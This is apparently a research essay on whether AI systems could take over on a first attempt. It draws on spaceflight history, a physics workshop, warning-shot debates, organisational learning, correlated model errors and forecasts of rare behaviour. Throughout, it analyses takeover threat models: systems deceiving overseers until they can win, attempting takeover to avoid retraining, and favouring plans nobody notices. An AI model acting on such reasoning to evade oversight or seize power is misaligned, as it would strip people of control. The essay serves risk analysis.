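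Both horizons have grown quickly. Mythos Preview has a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, and METR considers its current tasks unreliable beyond that length. AISI estimates in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) that the 80% horizon has been doubling roughly every four months. So current unreliability is a weak reason to expect AI systems to stay incompetent. METR's tasks resemble a takeover less than AISI's network does in one way, because they are mostly self-contained problems with clear criteria for success.

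The test with the least familiar content is ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that designs tests of general reasoning. It places a system in small game-like environments without instructions, so the system has to work out the rules and the goal by acting and watching what happens. Humans can solve every environment, and the score depends partly on how many actions the system needs compared with people who are also new to the environment.

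When the foundation released the test in March 2026, the best of the leading models scored about 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that feeds a model its observations and carries out its actions. It scored 99.9% with a different harness that used OpenAI's methods for managing the model's memory.

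The March scores were good evidence that skill at programming and mathematics did not carry over to unfamiliar environments. By September, the best model no longer showed this failure. One explanation is that general ability passed a threshold. Another is that developers had six months to learn what this kind of test requires and could practise on the foundation's public examples, so the type of environment would be familiar even though the details were new. The gap between the two harnesses fits either explanation. It also means that a system's competence at something new can depend heavily on the software around it, which people have to develop by trial and error.

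Exploring an ARC-AGI-3 environment takes a few actions, and a player who gets stuck can restart the level. The rules never change in response to the player. Like these environments, a first takeover attempt would be unfamiliar, but exploring would attract attention.

### Machines that had to work the first time

Soares uses Apollo 11, the usual example of a hard thing that people got right on the first try, to argue that skill can extend far beyond the tasks it was selected on. His point about selection is correct, but NASA relied on rehearsals and earlier probes as well as general intelligence. It had flown a crew around the Moon, tested the lander in Earth orbit, and, two months before the landing, flown another lander down to about 15 kilometres above the lunar surface. Five uncrewed probes had landed softly on the Moon, which showed that the ground would bear the weight. By July 1969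 the last 15 kilometres of the descent were the main part of the mission that no crew had flown.

NASA had simulated that part as well. Less than two weeks before launch, the flight controllers called off a practice landing because of a computer alarm, then learned that they should have continued. They went through the possible alarms and listed the ones that justified an abort. During the real descent the computer raised alarms of the same kind, and the controllers knew within seconds that the landing could go on. Neil Armstrong then had to fly past a boulder field that nobody had planned for, and he touched down with less than a minute of fuel left. The landing needed both rehearsal for foreseeable problems and general skill for the rest.

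Rockets have a worse record. Roughly half of new rockets have failed on their first attempt to reach orbit, though counts vary with the period and with what qualifies as a new rocket. Well-established rockets fail at most a few percent of the time. The designers of the new rockets that failed were highly skilled, had computer models, and had tested the engines on the ground. Still, about half of new rockets succeeded the first time, and a takeover attempt with those odds would be alarming.

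Experience with one rocket does seem to help with the next. SpaceX lost its first three Falcon 1 rockets, a small model, between 2006 and 2008 before the fourth reached orbit. Its much larger Falcon 9 then succeeded on its first flight in 2010, using engines SpaceX had developed for Falcon 1. The second position relies on this kind of transfer, although here the earlier experience was with a closely related machine and included three expensive failures.

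Transfer can also cause failure. The first Ariane 5, a European rocket, broke up about 40 seconds after lift-off in June 1996. Its guidance system reused software that had worked well on Ariane 4. Ariane 5 picked up sideways speed faster, so one number became too large for the space the software had set aside for it. The backup computer ran the same software and failed in the same way. According to the official inquiry, a ground test with the new rocket's expected flight path would have revealed the problem. Engineers had skipped that test partly because of the software's good record.

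Engineers can test for only some of the faults that destroy space probes. They couldn't have fully tested for the slow leak that probably destroyed Mars Observer, but a test could have found the fault that probably crashed the Mars Polar Lander in 1999. The lander seems to have registered the jolt of its legs unfolding as a landing and shut off its engines while still about 40 metres up. Engineers had tested the legs with wrongly wired sensors, and after fixing the wiring they repeated only part of the test.

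NASA's Curiosity rover landed safely on Mars in 2012 by a method nobody had used before. A hovering platform lowered it to the ground on cables. Earth's gravity and air are too different from those of Mars for a full trial, so engineers tested the parts separately. They put the parachute in a wind tunnel and flew the landing radar on a helicopter and a jet. They had to rely on calculation to predict how the parts would work together.

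### A ball, a ramp and a cup

The best small-scale study of this problem is a workshop by John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher who writes online as johnswentworth. *Lessons On How To Get Things Right On The First Try* (johnswentworth and Lorell, 2023) describes it through characters based on real participants. A metal ball rolls down a toy-car track and off the edge of a table, and participants have to place a cup on the floor so that the ball lands in it. They may measure anything and run parts of the course, such as rolling the ball to the bottom of the ramp and stopping it there, but they get only one complete run.

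Most people treat this as a school physics problem, using the height of the ramp to calculate the ball's speed at the bottom, and then the speed to calculate where it lands. One character gets a distance of 80 centimetres this way. She then remembers that some of the energy goes into making the ball spin. For a solid ball that rolls without slipping, the share is two sevenths, which cuts the speed by about 15% and would bring the landing point back to about 68 centimetres. Her corrected prediction is still wrong because the track is flexible and absorbs energy as it bends. She noticed the bending but ignored it because it seemed too hard to calculate.

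Only about 5 to 15% of participants succeed, and Wentworth attributes half of those successes to luck. One participant left out a factor of two, which happened to cancel their other mistakes. The people who do best film the ball at the bottom of the ramp and work out its speed from the video. They don't need to understand the ramp, because it affects the ball's flight only through that speed, and the flight follows simple laws. About half of this group succeeded, but there were only four of them, and two successes out of four are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 93%.

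Measuring the right thing was not always enough. One group had a good estimate of the speed from video but missed after averaging it with a worse estimate from theory to settle a disagreement. Another participant succeeded without video by watching the ramp bend and taking 10 to 15% off the calculated distance.

Readers of johnswentworth and Lorell disagreed about what the exercise means for AI. One took it as a metaphor for why an AI probably couldn't build advanced nanotechnology on its first try. Another answered that some people do get the ball into the cup, and a superintelligent system would presumably be at least as good at avoiding the messy parts of a problem. A third pointed out that the successful participants relied on measurements, and that equivalent measurements in nanotechnology would take difficult experiments, time and money. In a separate discussion, commenters noted that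 the first full nuclear test, in 1945, worked as planned after a rehearsal without the plutonium. But the explosion in a 1954 test was about two and a half times as powerful as its designers expected, because they had misjudged how one of the materials would behave.

The low success rate shows that general knowledge of physics is a poor substitute for measuring the actual ramp. But the people who measured it had no more practice at the full task than anyone else. They had a better way of approaching an unfamiliar problem, a kind of skill that could come from selection on other tasks.

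It is less clear how far a takeover would allow the same approach. A government may react differently to the same event in different months, whereas the ball lands in the same place every time. Testing how officials respond to a threat would also put them on their guard, unlike measuring the ball's speed, which doesn't change the ramp. Several readers assumed that even the workshop's rules would forbid rolling the ball to the bottom of the ramp, because that came so close to a full run. When one of them asked whether the exercise was possible without that roll, Wentworth thought it would be much harder.

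An AI system could practise some parts of a takeover in the course of ordinary work. Companies want systems that can write software, manage money and persuade customers, and they give systems feedback on these tasks. A system could test other parts only partially. It might rehearse against a simulated organisation, but the rehearsal would be only as good as the simulation's model of the people involved. Nothing in ordinary work would show how governments, companies and other AI systems behave once they realise that a takeover is under way.

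Getting better at the testable parts of a plan does little to make up for a part that a system can't test. Suppose a plan has ten testable parts, each with a 99% chance of working, and one untestable part with a 50% chance. The whole plan has about a 45% chance of working. Further training that made the ten testable parts perfect would raise this only to 50%. A capable planner would gain more by looking for a plan with a small untestable part, as NASA did when it left only the last 15 kilometres of the descent to the Moon untested before Apollo 11. For a takeover, that would probably mean a plan that nobody notices until it is too late to respond, and such a plan may not exist.

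## The case that many attempts supply the missing trials

SpaceX lost three Falcon 1 rockets before the fourth reached orbit, so the successful flight drew on three earlier attempts. Some people expect AI takeovers to go the same way. AI systems would try to take power and fail or get only partway, and later systems would learn something from each attempt about what works. The system that finally succeeded would then have many trials behind it, even though the success happened only once.

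A precursor failure is a failed or partial attempt at a similar act that leaves a record someone can learn from. If it also alerts people to the danger, it is a warning shot. Most of the debate is about warning shots, because the participants care about what humans would learn. But AI systems also can't learn from failures that never happen, so the same arguments are relevant to their competence.

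### How many failures to expect

Suppose every attempt has the same chance $p$ of success, whatever happened before. The first success then comes after exactly $k$ failures with probability $(1-p)^k p$, and the average number of failures is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} k\,(1-p)^k\,p = \frac{1-p}{p}$$

| Chance of success per attempt | Expected failures before the first success | Chance that the first attempt succeeds |
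|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 9 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 90% |

Failures are plentiful only if systems act when success is unlikely. If they all wait for a 90% chance, there will usually be no failure to learn from. The number of failures also varies widely around the average. At $p = 0.1$, about half of all series contain six failures or fewer.

A constant chance of success is unrealistic, since later systems will probably be more capable. Suppose the first attempt has a 1% chance and the chance doubles with each attempt until the eighth is certain to work. The expected number of failures before the first success is then about 5, compared with 99 if the chance stayed at 1%. The doubling could come from the lessons of earlier failures, or from developers building better models for ordinary customers. Either could produce the same series of results, so a run of failures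 that ends in a success doesn't show that anyone learned from the failures.

Failures also give much more practice at the beginning of a plan than at the end. If a plan has ten stages, each with an 80% chance of working, and the first failure ends the attempt, the whole plan works about 11% of the time. We should then expect about eight failures before a success. All eight test the first stage and about three reach the fifth, but there is only about a one in five chance that any of them reaches the tenth. In a takeover, the late stages are probably the ones in which governments and other AI systems have realised what is happening, and ordinary work can't test those stages either.

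Knowing only whether each attempt succeeded provides very little information, however many attempts there are. As calculated earlier, a failure provides 0.15 bits if the attempt had a 10% chance of success. The nine failures expected before the first success provide about 1.4 bits. With a 1% chance, 99 failures are expected, but each is so unsurprising that the total is still about 1.4 bits. For any constant, known chance of success $p$, the expected total stays below 1.45 bits. Choosing between two plans takes 1 bit, and the plan with a thousand yes-or-no choices needed 1,000. Failures can therefore supply the missing trials only if the record shows how each attempt failed.

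### Whether failed takeovers would come first

Carlsmith points out that people can still learn from failures short of existential catastrophe, such as catching AI systems attempting a takeover. His earlier *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) puts less emphasis than some other work on an extremely rapid rise in AI abilities or on one actor coming to dominate the world. A slower path with more actors would allow for more failed attempts.

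Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, expects researchers to learn a lot about alignment through experiments and trial and error. Sam Marks, another AI safety researcher, suggests that AI systems may try to deceive people before they are good at it, in which case people would catch them for a while. But a system caught deceiving people has not necessarily attempted a takeover.

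Some newer arguments for expecting failures depend on how companies now develop AI. Companies replace their models often, so a model that expects retraining to change its goals may attempt a takeover before that happens. Models' abilities are also uneven, so one that is excellent at hacking might be poor at something else a takeover requires, or might overestimate its abilities in a situation unlike its training. And if progress slows or stalls, the world could spend years with systems that can attempt a takeover but can't succeed.

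In an online exchange from the early 2020s, AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo rejects the idea that failed takeovers, or "sordid stumbles", will come before successful ones. He argues that if AI systems learn to deceive people, and to tell whether they could currently take over, before they are able to take over, none will try until it is likely to succeed, so the first attempt should work. This doesn't require a sudden jump in ability. He compares it to a mutiny, in which discontent grows gradually but the crew stays quiet until it is strong enough to win.

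His main opponent in the exchange accepted that a successful takeover might come without a failed one before it, but thought this mattered little because smaller incidents would make people more careful. The opponent gave rough probabilities for incidents of increasing severity, assuming in each case that AI systems capable of deliberately causing that much damage already do a significant amount of work, that nobody has solved the problem in practice, and that abilities grow without a sudden jump.

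| Severity | Example | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Minor damage, mostly to reputation | An assistant pretends it can't use a scheduling tool because it prefers email | 95% |
| Comparable to a crime | A system in charge of a company embezzles money | 90% |
| Huge news | A system blows up a building after hiding its plans from everyone | 60% |
| Failed takeover | A system tries to take over the world and fails | 20% |

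The opponent offered the 20% mainly as a refusal to rule the event out. The probabilities are one person's guesses, and the incidents given high probabilities least resemble a takeover. A system that embezzles money gets some practice at concealment and finance, but none at holding power against a government that fights back. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 were also far from the bottom row of the table.

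The 20% is too low for present purposes because the opponent leaves out takeover attempts that other AI systems defeat. The opponent excludes them because humans would already have lost meaningful control by then, so a warning would not help them. AI systems could still learn a great deal from such attempts.

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a clear warning will come. *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, answers "Maybe". They argue that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence doesn't destroy a tenth of the planet, just as primates a tenth of the way to being human-like didn't travel a tenth of the distance to the Moon. In their view, a superintelligence would not make a clumsy mistake that let people shut it down at the last second, so a disaster that served as a warning would almost certainly come from a much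 less capable system. If so, the recorded failures would come from systems very different from the one that eventually takes over.

Kokotajlo's argument is convincing for a single system that judges its own chances well and loses little by waiting. It is weaker when there are many systems from several developers, because preventing every failed attempt would require all of them to judge well or hold back for some other reason. But a few reckless systems would produce only a few failures, far short of the steady supply of trials that selection normally uses.

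### Whether earlier attempts teach enough

Yudkowsky's May 2026 essay on humanity's single chance at safe superintelligence is partly a reply to people who say that developers can learn from weaker systems first. He agrees that they can learn something, as the builders of Mars Observer and the Maginot Line had from earlier experience, but he asks whether such lessons are enough when conditions change. He compares the problem to deciding whom to trust with a billion dollars. Lending someone ten dollars is a poor test, because a thief can see that ten dollars isn't worth stealing.

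Readers disagreed about whether anyone had ever denied this. One of them collected passages in which Christiano, Marks and Carlsmith stress learning from early failures, and accused the three of attacking a claim Yudkowsky doesn't make. Explaining that early failures teach something doesn't answer the question of whether they teach enough. Others thought the quoted passages were reasonable responses to Yudkowsky's earlier writing, which sometimes seemed to say that early experiments teach very little. They thought the real disagreement was about how far lessons from weaker AI systems carry over to stronger ones, and that the essay doesn't settle this. They seem right, because the essay's main examples are all failed projects, which can't show how often preparation is enough.

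The same question applies to an AI system that learns from failed takeovers. One reader suggests that an attempt is more of a first try the less it resembles all earlier attempts combined. By this standard, even the hundredth takeover attempt could be largely a first try if it got further than the other ninety-nine. In the ten-stage plan, a system that reaches the last stage has many precedents for the early stages but usually none for the last.

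A failure can also destroy the means of learning from it. The essay gives the example of Viking 1, a NASA lander that worked on the surface of Mars for six years. Its engineers could update its software by radio, and in November 1982 they sent an update to protect its ageing battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could not receive a correction, and NASA never regained contact. An AI system whose attempt fails might likewise lose its copies, its records, or the channel for passing them on.

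The reader who pointed out that Germany's attack on France was also a first try doubted that people would take lasting steps to prevent further takeover attempts after one failed. If developers tightened their security for a few months and then carried on, the attempts would continue, as they must for failures to serve as trials.

If the attempts never stop, one may eventually succeed even if no system learns from the failures. A further comment applies a standard result about infinite series. If the attempts are independent, eventual success is certain unless their chances shrink fast enough for the sum to stay finite. Suppose the $n$th attempt has a chance of $10\%/n$, so the first has 10%, the second 5% and the tenth 1%. Success is still certain eventually, although it takes about 500 attempts for the chance of at least one success to reach 50%. If the chance falls as $10\%/n^2$ instead,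 the probability that any attempt ever succeeds is only about 16%. Many failed attempts would therefore be a bad sign for humanity even if AI systems couldn't learn from them, unless each failure led people to make the next attempt much harder.

### What organisations learn from a few events

Companies, armies and hospitals also have to prepare for events they rarely experience. *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) describes two broad strategies. An organisation can learn more from the events that did happen by recording many aspects of each and comparing several interpretations. It can also create substitutes for experience by studying near misses, such as two aircraft almost colliding, or by imagining events that never happened, as an army does in a war game. March and colleagues warn that these methods don't guarantee valid knowledge or better performance.

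AI systems seem well suited to both strategies. A log of a failed attempt could contain every command and message, and a thousand copies of a model could study it and simulate alternatives. But one detailed case usually supports several explanations. If an attempt had fifty unusual features, the log may not show which mattered. A thousand copies of one model may also agree on a wrong explanation, because they tend to make the same mistakes.

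In *Failing to Learn?*, the best-known statistical study in this field, Madsen and Desai (2010) asked whether organisations that launch satellites and spacecraft learn more from failures or from successes. According to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*, they analysed more than 4,600 launches from nine countries between 1957 and 2004, of which 426 failed. Organisations that had experienced failures were less likely to fail later. Madsen and Desai also estimated that, after a year, organisations kept 89% of what they had learned from failures but only 34% of what they had learned from successes. If those rates stayed constant, 56% of the knowledge from failures would remain after five years, and less than 1% of the knowledge from successes.

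If these figures are right, a few failures can teach a lot. But the figures may come partly from the statistical method, which estimates how the chance of failure depends on the numbers of past successes and past failures together. In *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, Bennett and Snyder (2017) applied this method to randomly generated series of 1,000 trials, with a fixed 1% chance of failure on each trial. No learning could take place, yet the method found statistically significant effects in most of the series.

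We can group the trials in a series by how many failures came before them. Each failure ends a group, so every group except possibly the last is a run of successes followed by one failure. The failure therefore comes when the group's count of past successes is highest, and the method estimates that past successes make failure more likely. The overall failure rate doesn't rise, so the method offsets that effect by estimating that past failures make failure less likely, which looks exactly like learning from failure.

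Bennett and Snyder then examined more than 111,000 liver transplants in the United States, where about 1.1% of patients died within a day. Using the usual method on a subset of the data, they found learning from failure, but they found an effect about twice as large when they assigned the deaths at random. They also used a method without this flaw to test whether a death affected the outcome of the next transplant at the same hospital. The next patient's risk was about 0.7 percentage points higher after a death, but that estimate is imprecise, and a temporary problem at the hospital could explain it. This method would also miss lessons that take months to have an effect.

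Bennett and Snyder list the rocket study among those that use the flawed method, but they don't claim to have refuted it, because it differs in details that may reduce the problem. Still, the launch figures only weakly support the idea that a few failures are enough. Studies based on observation and interviews are no more encouraging. Bennett and Snyder cite a study by Anita Tucker and Amy Edmondson in which hospitals did not learn from the problems that nurses met every day. Edmondson also asked executives how many of their organisations' failures deserved blame, and most said 2 to 5%. When she asked how many were treated as blameworthy, they said 70 to 90%, which gives employees a good reason to hide their mistakes.

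Near misses are easy to overlook. In 2002 the space shuttle Atlantis lost a piece of insulating foam during launch but completed its mission, and NASA investigated only briefly. In early 2003 foam from the same part of the system fatally damaged Columbia, and investigators reviewed 30,000 documents. strategy+business reports that Madsen and Desai found organisations poor at learning from small failures and near misses. An AI system could have the same difficulty with partial acts. If it moves money or copies itself without being caught, the act looks like a success, and the system may have no evidence of how close someone came to noticing.

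Missing cases can also mislead a learner. In 2003 Jerker Denrell, who studies how organisations learn, modelled what happens when managers study only surviving companies. Suppose 100 companies follow a bold strategy, and half of them earn 10 million dollars while the other half lose 20 million and close. Another 100 follow a cautious strategy and earn 2 million each. The bold strategy loses 5 million on average, but among the surviving companies it appears to earn five times as much as the cautious one.

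The record of AI takeover attempts would have different gaps. It would contain no successes and mostly cover attempts that people had detected. A later system could read about an attempt in which a large purchase of computing power exposed the plan. It would not know how many other systems had made similar purchases without anyone noticing, so it couldn't tell whether the purchase was a mistake or the earlier system was unlucky.

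An organisation that loses a rocket usually survives, keeps the data, and flies again under the same laws of physics. An AI system whose takeover attempt fails may lose its access to computers and never see the data. Its successors would also face people who had changed their defences. A successor that did get the data would have one advantage over most organisations, because it could keep an exact copy and forget nothing.

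How close the failed plan was to working also matters. A fire in the cabin of Apollo 1 killed its three astronauts during a launch rehearsal in 1967. The engineers understood the spacecraft well enough to trace the probable cause to a worn wire near a leaking coolant pipe, and six of the seven later missions that tried to land on the Moon succeeded. If Anyone Builds It contrasts them with alchemists, who watched colleagues go mad without knowing which substance was the poison. The contrast is about AI companies, but it applies equally to an AI system that fails at a takeover. One failure might show the system what to change if it understands well how governments react, but otherwise it may learn only that the plan failed.

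## The case that only the most capable system needs to succeed

Suppose a thousand AI systems could each attempt a takeover, and 999 of them would fail. The average system would be hopeless at it, but humanity would still lose control if the remaining one tried. On this view, the important system is the one most skilled at takeover.

This case relies on selection much less than the other positions do. Making a rare trait common takes many rounds of keeping and copying, but a population can vary enough to contain an outlier before the first round. How far ahead the outlier is depends on how many systems there are, how their skill is distributed, and how much they have in common.

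### How far ahead the best system would be

Suppose that skill at takeovers follows a normal distribution and that each system's skill is independent of the others'. The best of 10 systems is then on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 is 2.51 above it, and the best of 1,000 is 3.24 above it. For large numbers, the best of $N$ systems is close to

$$\sqrt{2\ln N} - \frac{\ln\ln N + \ln 4\pi}{2\sqrt{2\ln N}}$$

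which follows from a limit law in *Asymptotic Distributions of Largest Pearson Correlation Coefficients under Dependent Structures* (2023). This grows very slowly because the normal distribution has thin tails. About one system in 740 is more than 3 standard deviations above the mean, one in 32,000 is more than 4 above it, and one in 3.5 million is more than 5 above it.

Extreme values are much more common in a heavy-tailed distribution than in a normal one. The table compares the normal distribution with a Pareto distribution with exponent 3, in which the share of systems above a given level falls by a factor of eight each time the level doubles.

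| Number of systems | Best system, normal distribution | Best system, heavy-tailed distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 13.9 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 32.0 |

*(Expected standard deviations above the mean.)*

The shape of the distribution also affects how far the best system is ahead of the second best, which may be helping to defend against it. Among 1,000 systems, the expected lead is about 0.3 standard deviations in the normal case and about 5 in the heavy-tailed case.

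Human achievement often looks heavy-tailed. Daniel and Todd report in *How much does performance differ between people?* that the top 0.5% of companies funded by the start-up investor Y Combinator account for more than two thirds of the total market value. But a slightly better company can take most of a market, so differences in market value can exaggerate differences in ability. Beck, Beatty and Sackett (2013) argue in *The Role of Measurement Characteristics in Observed Departures from Normality* that the extreme skew other researchers had found in job performance may come from the measures those researchers used. Nobody knows whether skill at takeovers would be heavy-tailed.

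If the tails are thin, the average matters more than this position suggests. Suppose a takeover requires skill 4 standard deviations above today's average. With 1,000 independent systems, there is about a 3% chance that at least one is good enough. Increasing the number of systems tenfold raises this chance to 27%. Keeping 1,000 systems but improving the average by one standard deviation raises it to 74%.

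### Many systems and many tries

The best of many systems is easy to confuse with the best of many tries by one system. When systems differ in skill, the best one would probably do well again. When one system tries many times, its skill stays the same and it may simply get lucky once. If each try succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $N$ tries is

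$$1-(1-p)^N$$

If a system has a probability $p = 0.001$ of succeeding on each of $N = 1{,}000$ independent occasions, its chance of succeeding at least once is 63%, even though it would almost certainly fail on any one of them.

The argument that only the most capable system needs to succeed assumes that a failure doesn't prevent the next try. Suppose each try has a 0.1% chance of succeeding, and each failure has a 1% chance of alerting defenders who then stop all further tries. The chance of ever succeeding is then about 9%, even with no other limit on the number of tries. If each failure has a 10% chance of alerting defenders, the chance of ever succeeding is about 1%.

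The tries also have to be independent. A success rate of 0.1% could mean that a system has one chance in a thousand at every task, or that it always succeeds at one task in a thousand and always fails at the rest. A thousand tries at a single randomly chosen task give a 63% chance of at least one success in the first case, but only 0.1% in the second.

Real models show a mixture of the two. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five safety-trained models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, choosing the most probable word at each step, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%, so 10,000 tries still produced nothing harmful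 for about 82% of the requests. Failed tries also had no consequences, since the model didn't become more suspicious after each refusal.

### Copies that fail together

Systems that resemble each other produce weaker outliers. If every pair of systems has the same correlation $\rho$ in skill, the skill of system $i$ is

$$X_i = \sqrt{\rho}\,Z + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,\varepsilon_i$$

where $Z$ is a part that all the systems share and $\varepsilon_i$ is a part that belongs to system $i$ alone. *Maximum of sparsely equicorrelated Gaussian fields and applications* (2026) uses the same decomposition. Only the second part separates the best system from the average, so the expected gap between them shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. For 1,000 systems with $\rho = 0.9$, it falls from 3.24 standard deviations to about 1.02, which is roughly what four independent systems would give.

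The shared part raises or lowers every system's skill together. In the example where a takeover requires 4 standard deviations, a correlation of 0.9 reduces the chance that at least one of the 1,000 systems is good enough from about 3% to about 0.1%. But if one system is good enough, others are much more likely to be nearly as good.

Nobody can measure $\rho$ for takeovers, so the nearest available evidence is whether models make the same mistakes on ordinary questions. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) uses 2.5 million answers from 15 small and medium-sized open models to 529 questions that call for a rough numerical estimate. Across the questions, errors had a correlation of 0.91 between two answers from the same model and 0.59 between answers from different models. If these figures also applied to skill at takeovers,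 the best of 1,000 copies of one model would be about 1 standard deviation above the copies' average, and the best of 50 different models would be about 1.4 standard deviations above theirs.

On any single question, the answers from copies of a model scattered independently around the same typical answer, which was often wrong by a factor of ten or more. Averaging the answers of thirty copies reduced the error by only 1.7% in the median case, whereas averaging would have reduced it by at least 74% if the answers had scattered around the truth. Debate made the copies agree more but didn't make them noticeably more accurate. Setting the models to answer more randomly changed the error of the averaged answer by about 1% at most.

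Different instructions may not add much variety either. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) compares programs from twelve models and finds that prompting strategy had a negligible influence on whether the programs failed together. The choice of model mattered most, and programs from the same model were more likely to fail on the same inputs. A company that runs a million copies of one model with a million different instructions may therefore have few outliers among them.

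Using models from several companies helps less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice answers from 71 models on one public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. This matters because the most accurate models are the most likely to be capable of a takeover.

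Correlations between pairs of models can also understate how often every model fails at once. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems (5.2%), while a standard statistical model based on the pairwise correlations predicted about 2%. Only 17 problems is a small sample, and errors in the answer key would produce the same pattern. If the result is right, there are some tasks that every available model fails, and adding more models of the same kind doesn't help.

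*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tests forecasting, which is closer to the kind of judgement a takeover needs. Three older models from different companies forecast 568 events, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Spiro gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. Part of any such correlation is automatic, because all forecasts of an event are compared with the same outcome. Two forecasters who always say 50% have perfectly correlated errors even if they have nothing else in common.

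Other results are more favourable to the outlier view. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how often pairs drawn from 38 models gave the same wrong answer, correcting for each model's error rate and for how tempting the wrong answers were to other models. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, agreement averaged about 0.17 for the pairs whose writing was most alike by their measure and 0.09 for the least alike. These figures are not comparable with the correlations above, since the correction removes part of what all the models share, but they show that errors overlap much less in some pairs of models than in others.

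Shared mistakes also do more harm to a group that has to agree on one answer than to a group that needs only one member to be right. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the best of 15 models answered 90.5% of the questions correctly, while a majority vote of all 15 was correct on 84.3%. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. Yet at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, including most of those that the best model got wrong. Some of these successes may have been lucky guesses, but it is still risky to judge a population by its best overall member, because the system that succeeds at a takeover might not be the one that usually performs best.

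### Predicting extremes from smaller samples

If the danger comes from rare extremes, developers would like to predict them. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for predicting rare harmful behaviour. A developer may test a model on a thousand queries and then release it to users who send billions. Even if every test answer is safe, some queries come closer than others to producing a harmful one.

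For each test query, Jones and colleagues estimate the probability $p$ that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. They convert this to a score,

$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$$

and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores. Extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima, gives a reason to expect the highest score to rise by a constant amount each time the number of queries grows tenfold. For example, suppose the most dangerous of 100 queries has a one in a million chance of producing a harmful answer, and the most dangerous of 1,000 has a one in 10,000 chance. The line then predicts about one in 460 for the worst of 10,000 queries and one in 60 for the worst of 100,000.

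Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. In most of the tests, they measured the probability of one specific harmful text, which takes less computation than checking every possible harmful answer. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to predict the result for 90,000. The average error across all settings was about a factor of 50, so some of the other forecasts must have been very poor. A simpler method, which fits a curve to all the scores and not just the highest ones, had an average error of about a factor of 250 and usually underestimated the danger.

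They also gave a model 100,000 different background instructions, such as to act as a sales or medical assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average. Where no test instruction had made the bad choice more likely than not, the average error was 0.14, only slightly lower than the simpler method's 0.18.

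Angell and colleagues estimate the probability that a model gives any harmful answer to a query, rather than the probability of one specific text. They alter the model so that it gives harmful answers more often, then weight each answer by how likely the original model was to produce it. This matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The probability can depend heavily on how a request is worded. One model had about a one in a million chance of giving a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, but a 19% chance when the question was reworded.

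Angell and colleagues then used 30% of a set of 7,725 reworded requests to predict the worst case among the other 70%. If $F(\tau)$ is the share of requests whose probability of a harmful answer is at most $\tau$, the chance that at least one of $n$ new requests has a probability above $\tau$ is $1 - F(\tau)^n$. They call the predictions reliable, based on a graph comparing them with the actual results. The test was fairly easy because they split the requests at random, so different wordings of the same question could appear in both parts.

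Both methods show that behaviour absent from a small test can appear predictably in a larger one. But they deal with the most dangerous of many inputs to one model, and with what the model will say or choose. An unusual instruction might make a model choose power in a quiz without making it better at gaining power. To forecast extreme competence in the same way, developers would need to measure small chances of success at a takeover, which no test does. Both methods also assume later queries resemble earlier ones, which is doubtful for a situation no system has faced before.

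### When the best result is mostly luck

An extreme result may be a poor sign of skill. Denrell and Liu argue in *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability* (2012) that the very best performers can be less able, on average, than those just below them. Liu and Tsay explain in *A normative theory of luck* (2023) that results in this model depend on merit and on how strongly early success leads to more success. The strength of this feedback varies more between people than merit does. The most extreme results therefore come mainly from people whose early luck multiplied, while the second-best group has the highest expected merit.

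Liu and Tsay give an example from pop music, based on 8,297 acts in the American charts between 1980 and 2008. Acts with a top-20 hit reached no higher than about 40th to 45th, on average, with their next single. Acts whose last single had peaked between 22nd and 30th had the best expected position for their next one.

Recklessness can have a similar effect. Liu and Tsay also describe a 1991 model by James March in which many firms compete and only the top result counts. As the number of firms grows, the firm whose results vary most becomes more likely to win, regardless of its average result.

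To see how strong this effect can be, suppose the results of 900 careful AI systems average 1 with a standard deviation of 1, and the results of 100 reckless systems average 0 with a standard deviation of 2.

| Result above | Expected careful systems | Expected reckless systems | Reckless share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 143 | 16 | 10% |
| 3 | 20 | 7 | 25% |
| 4 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 65% |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.6 | 96% |

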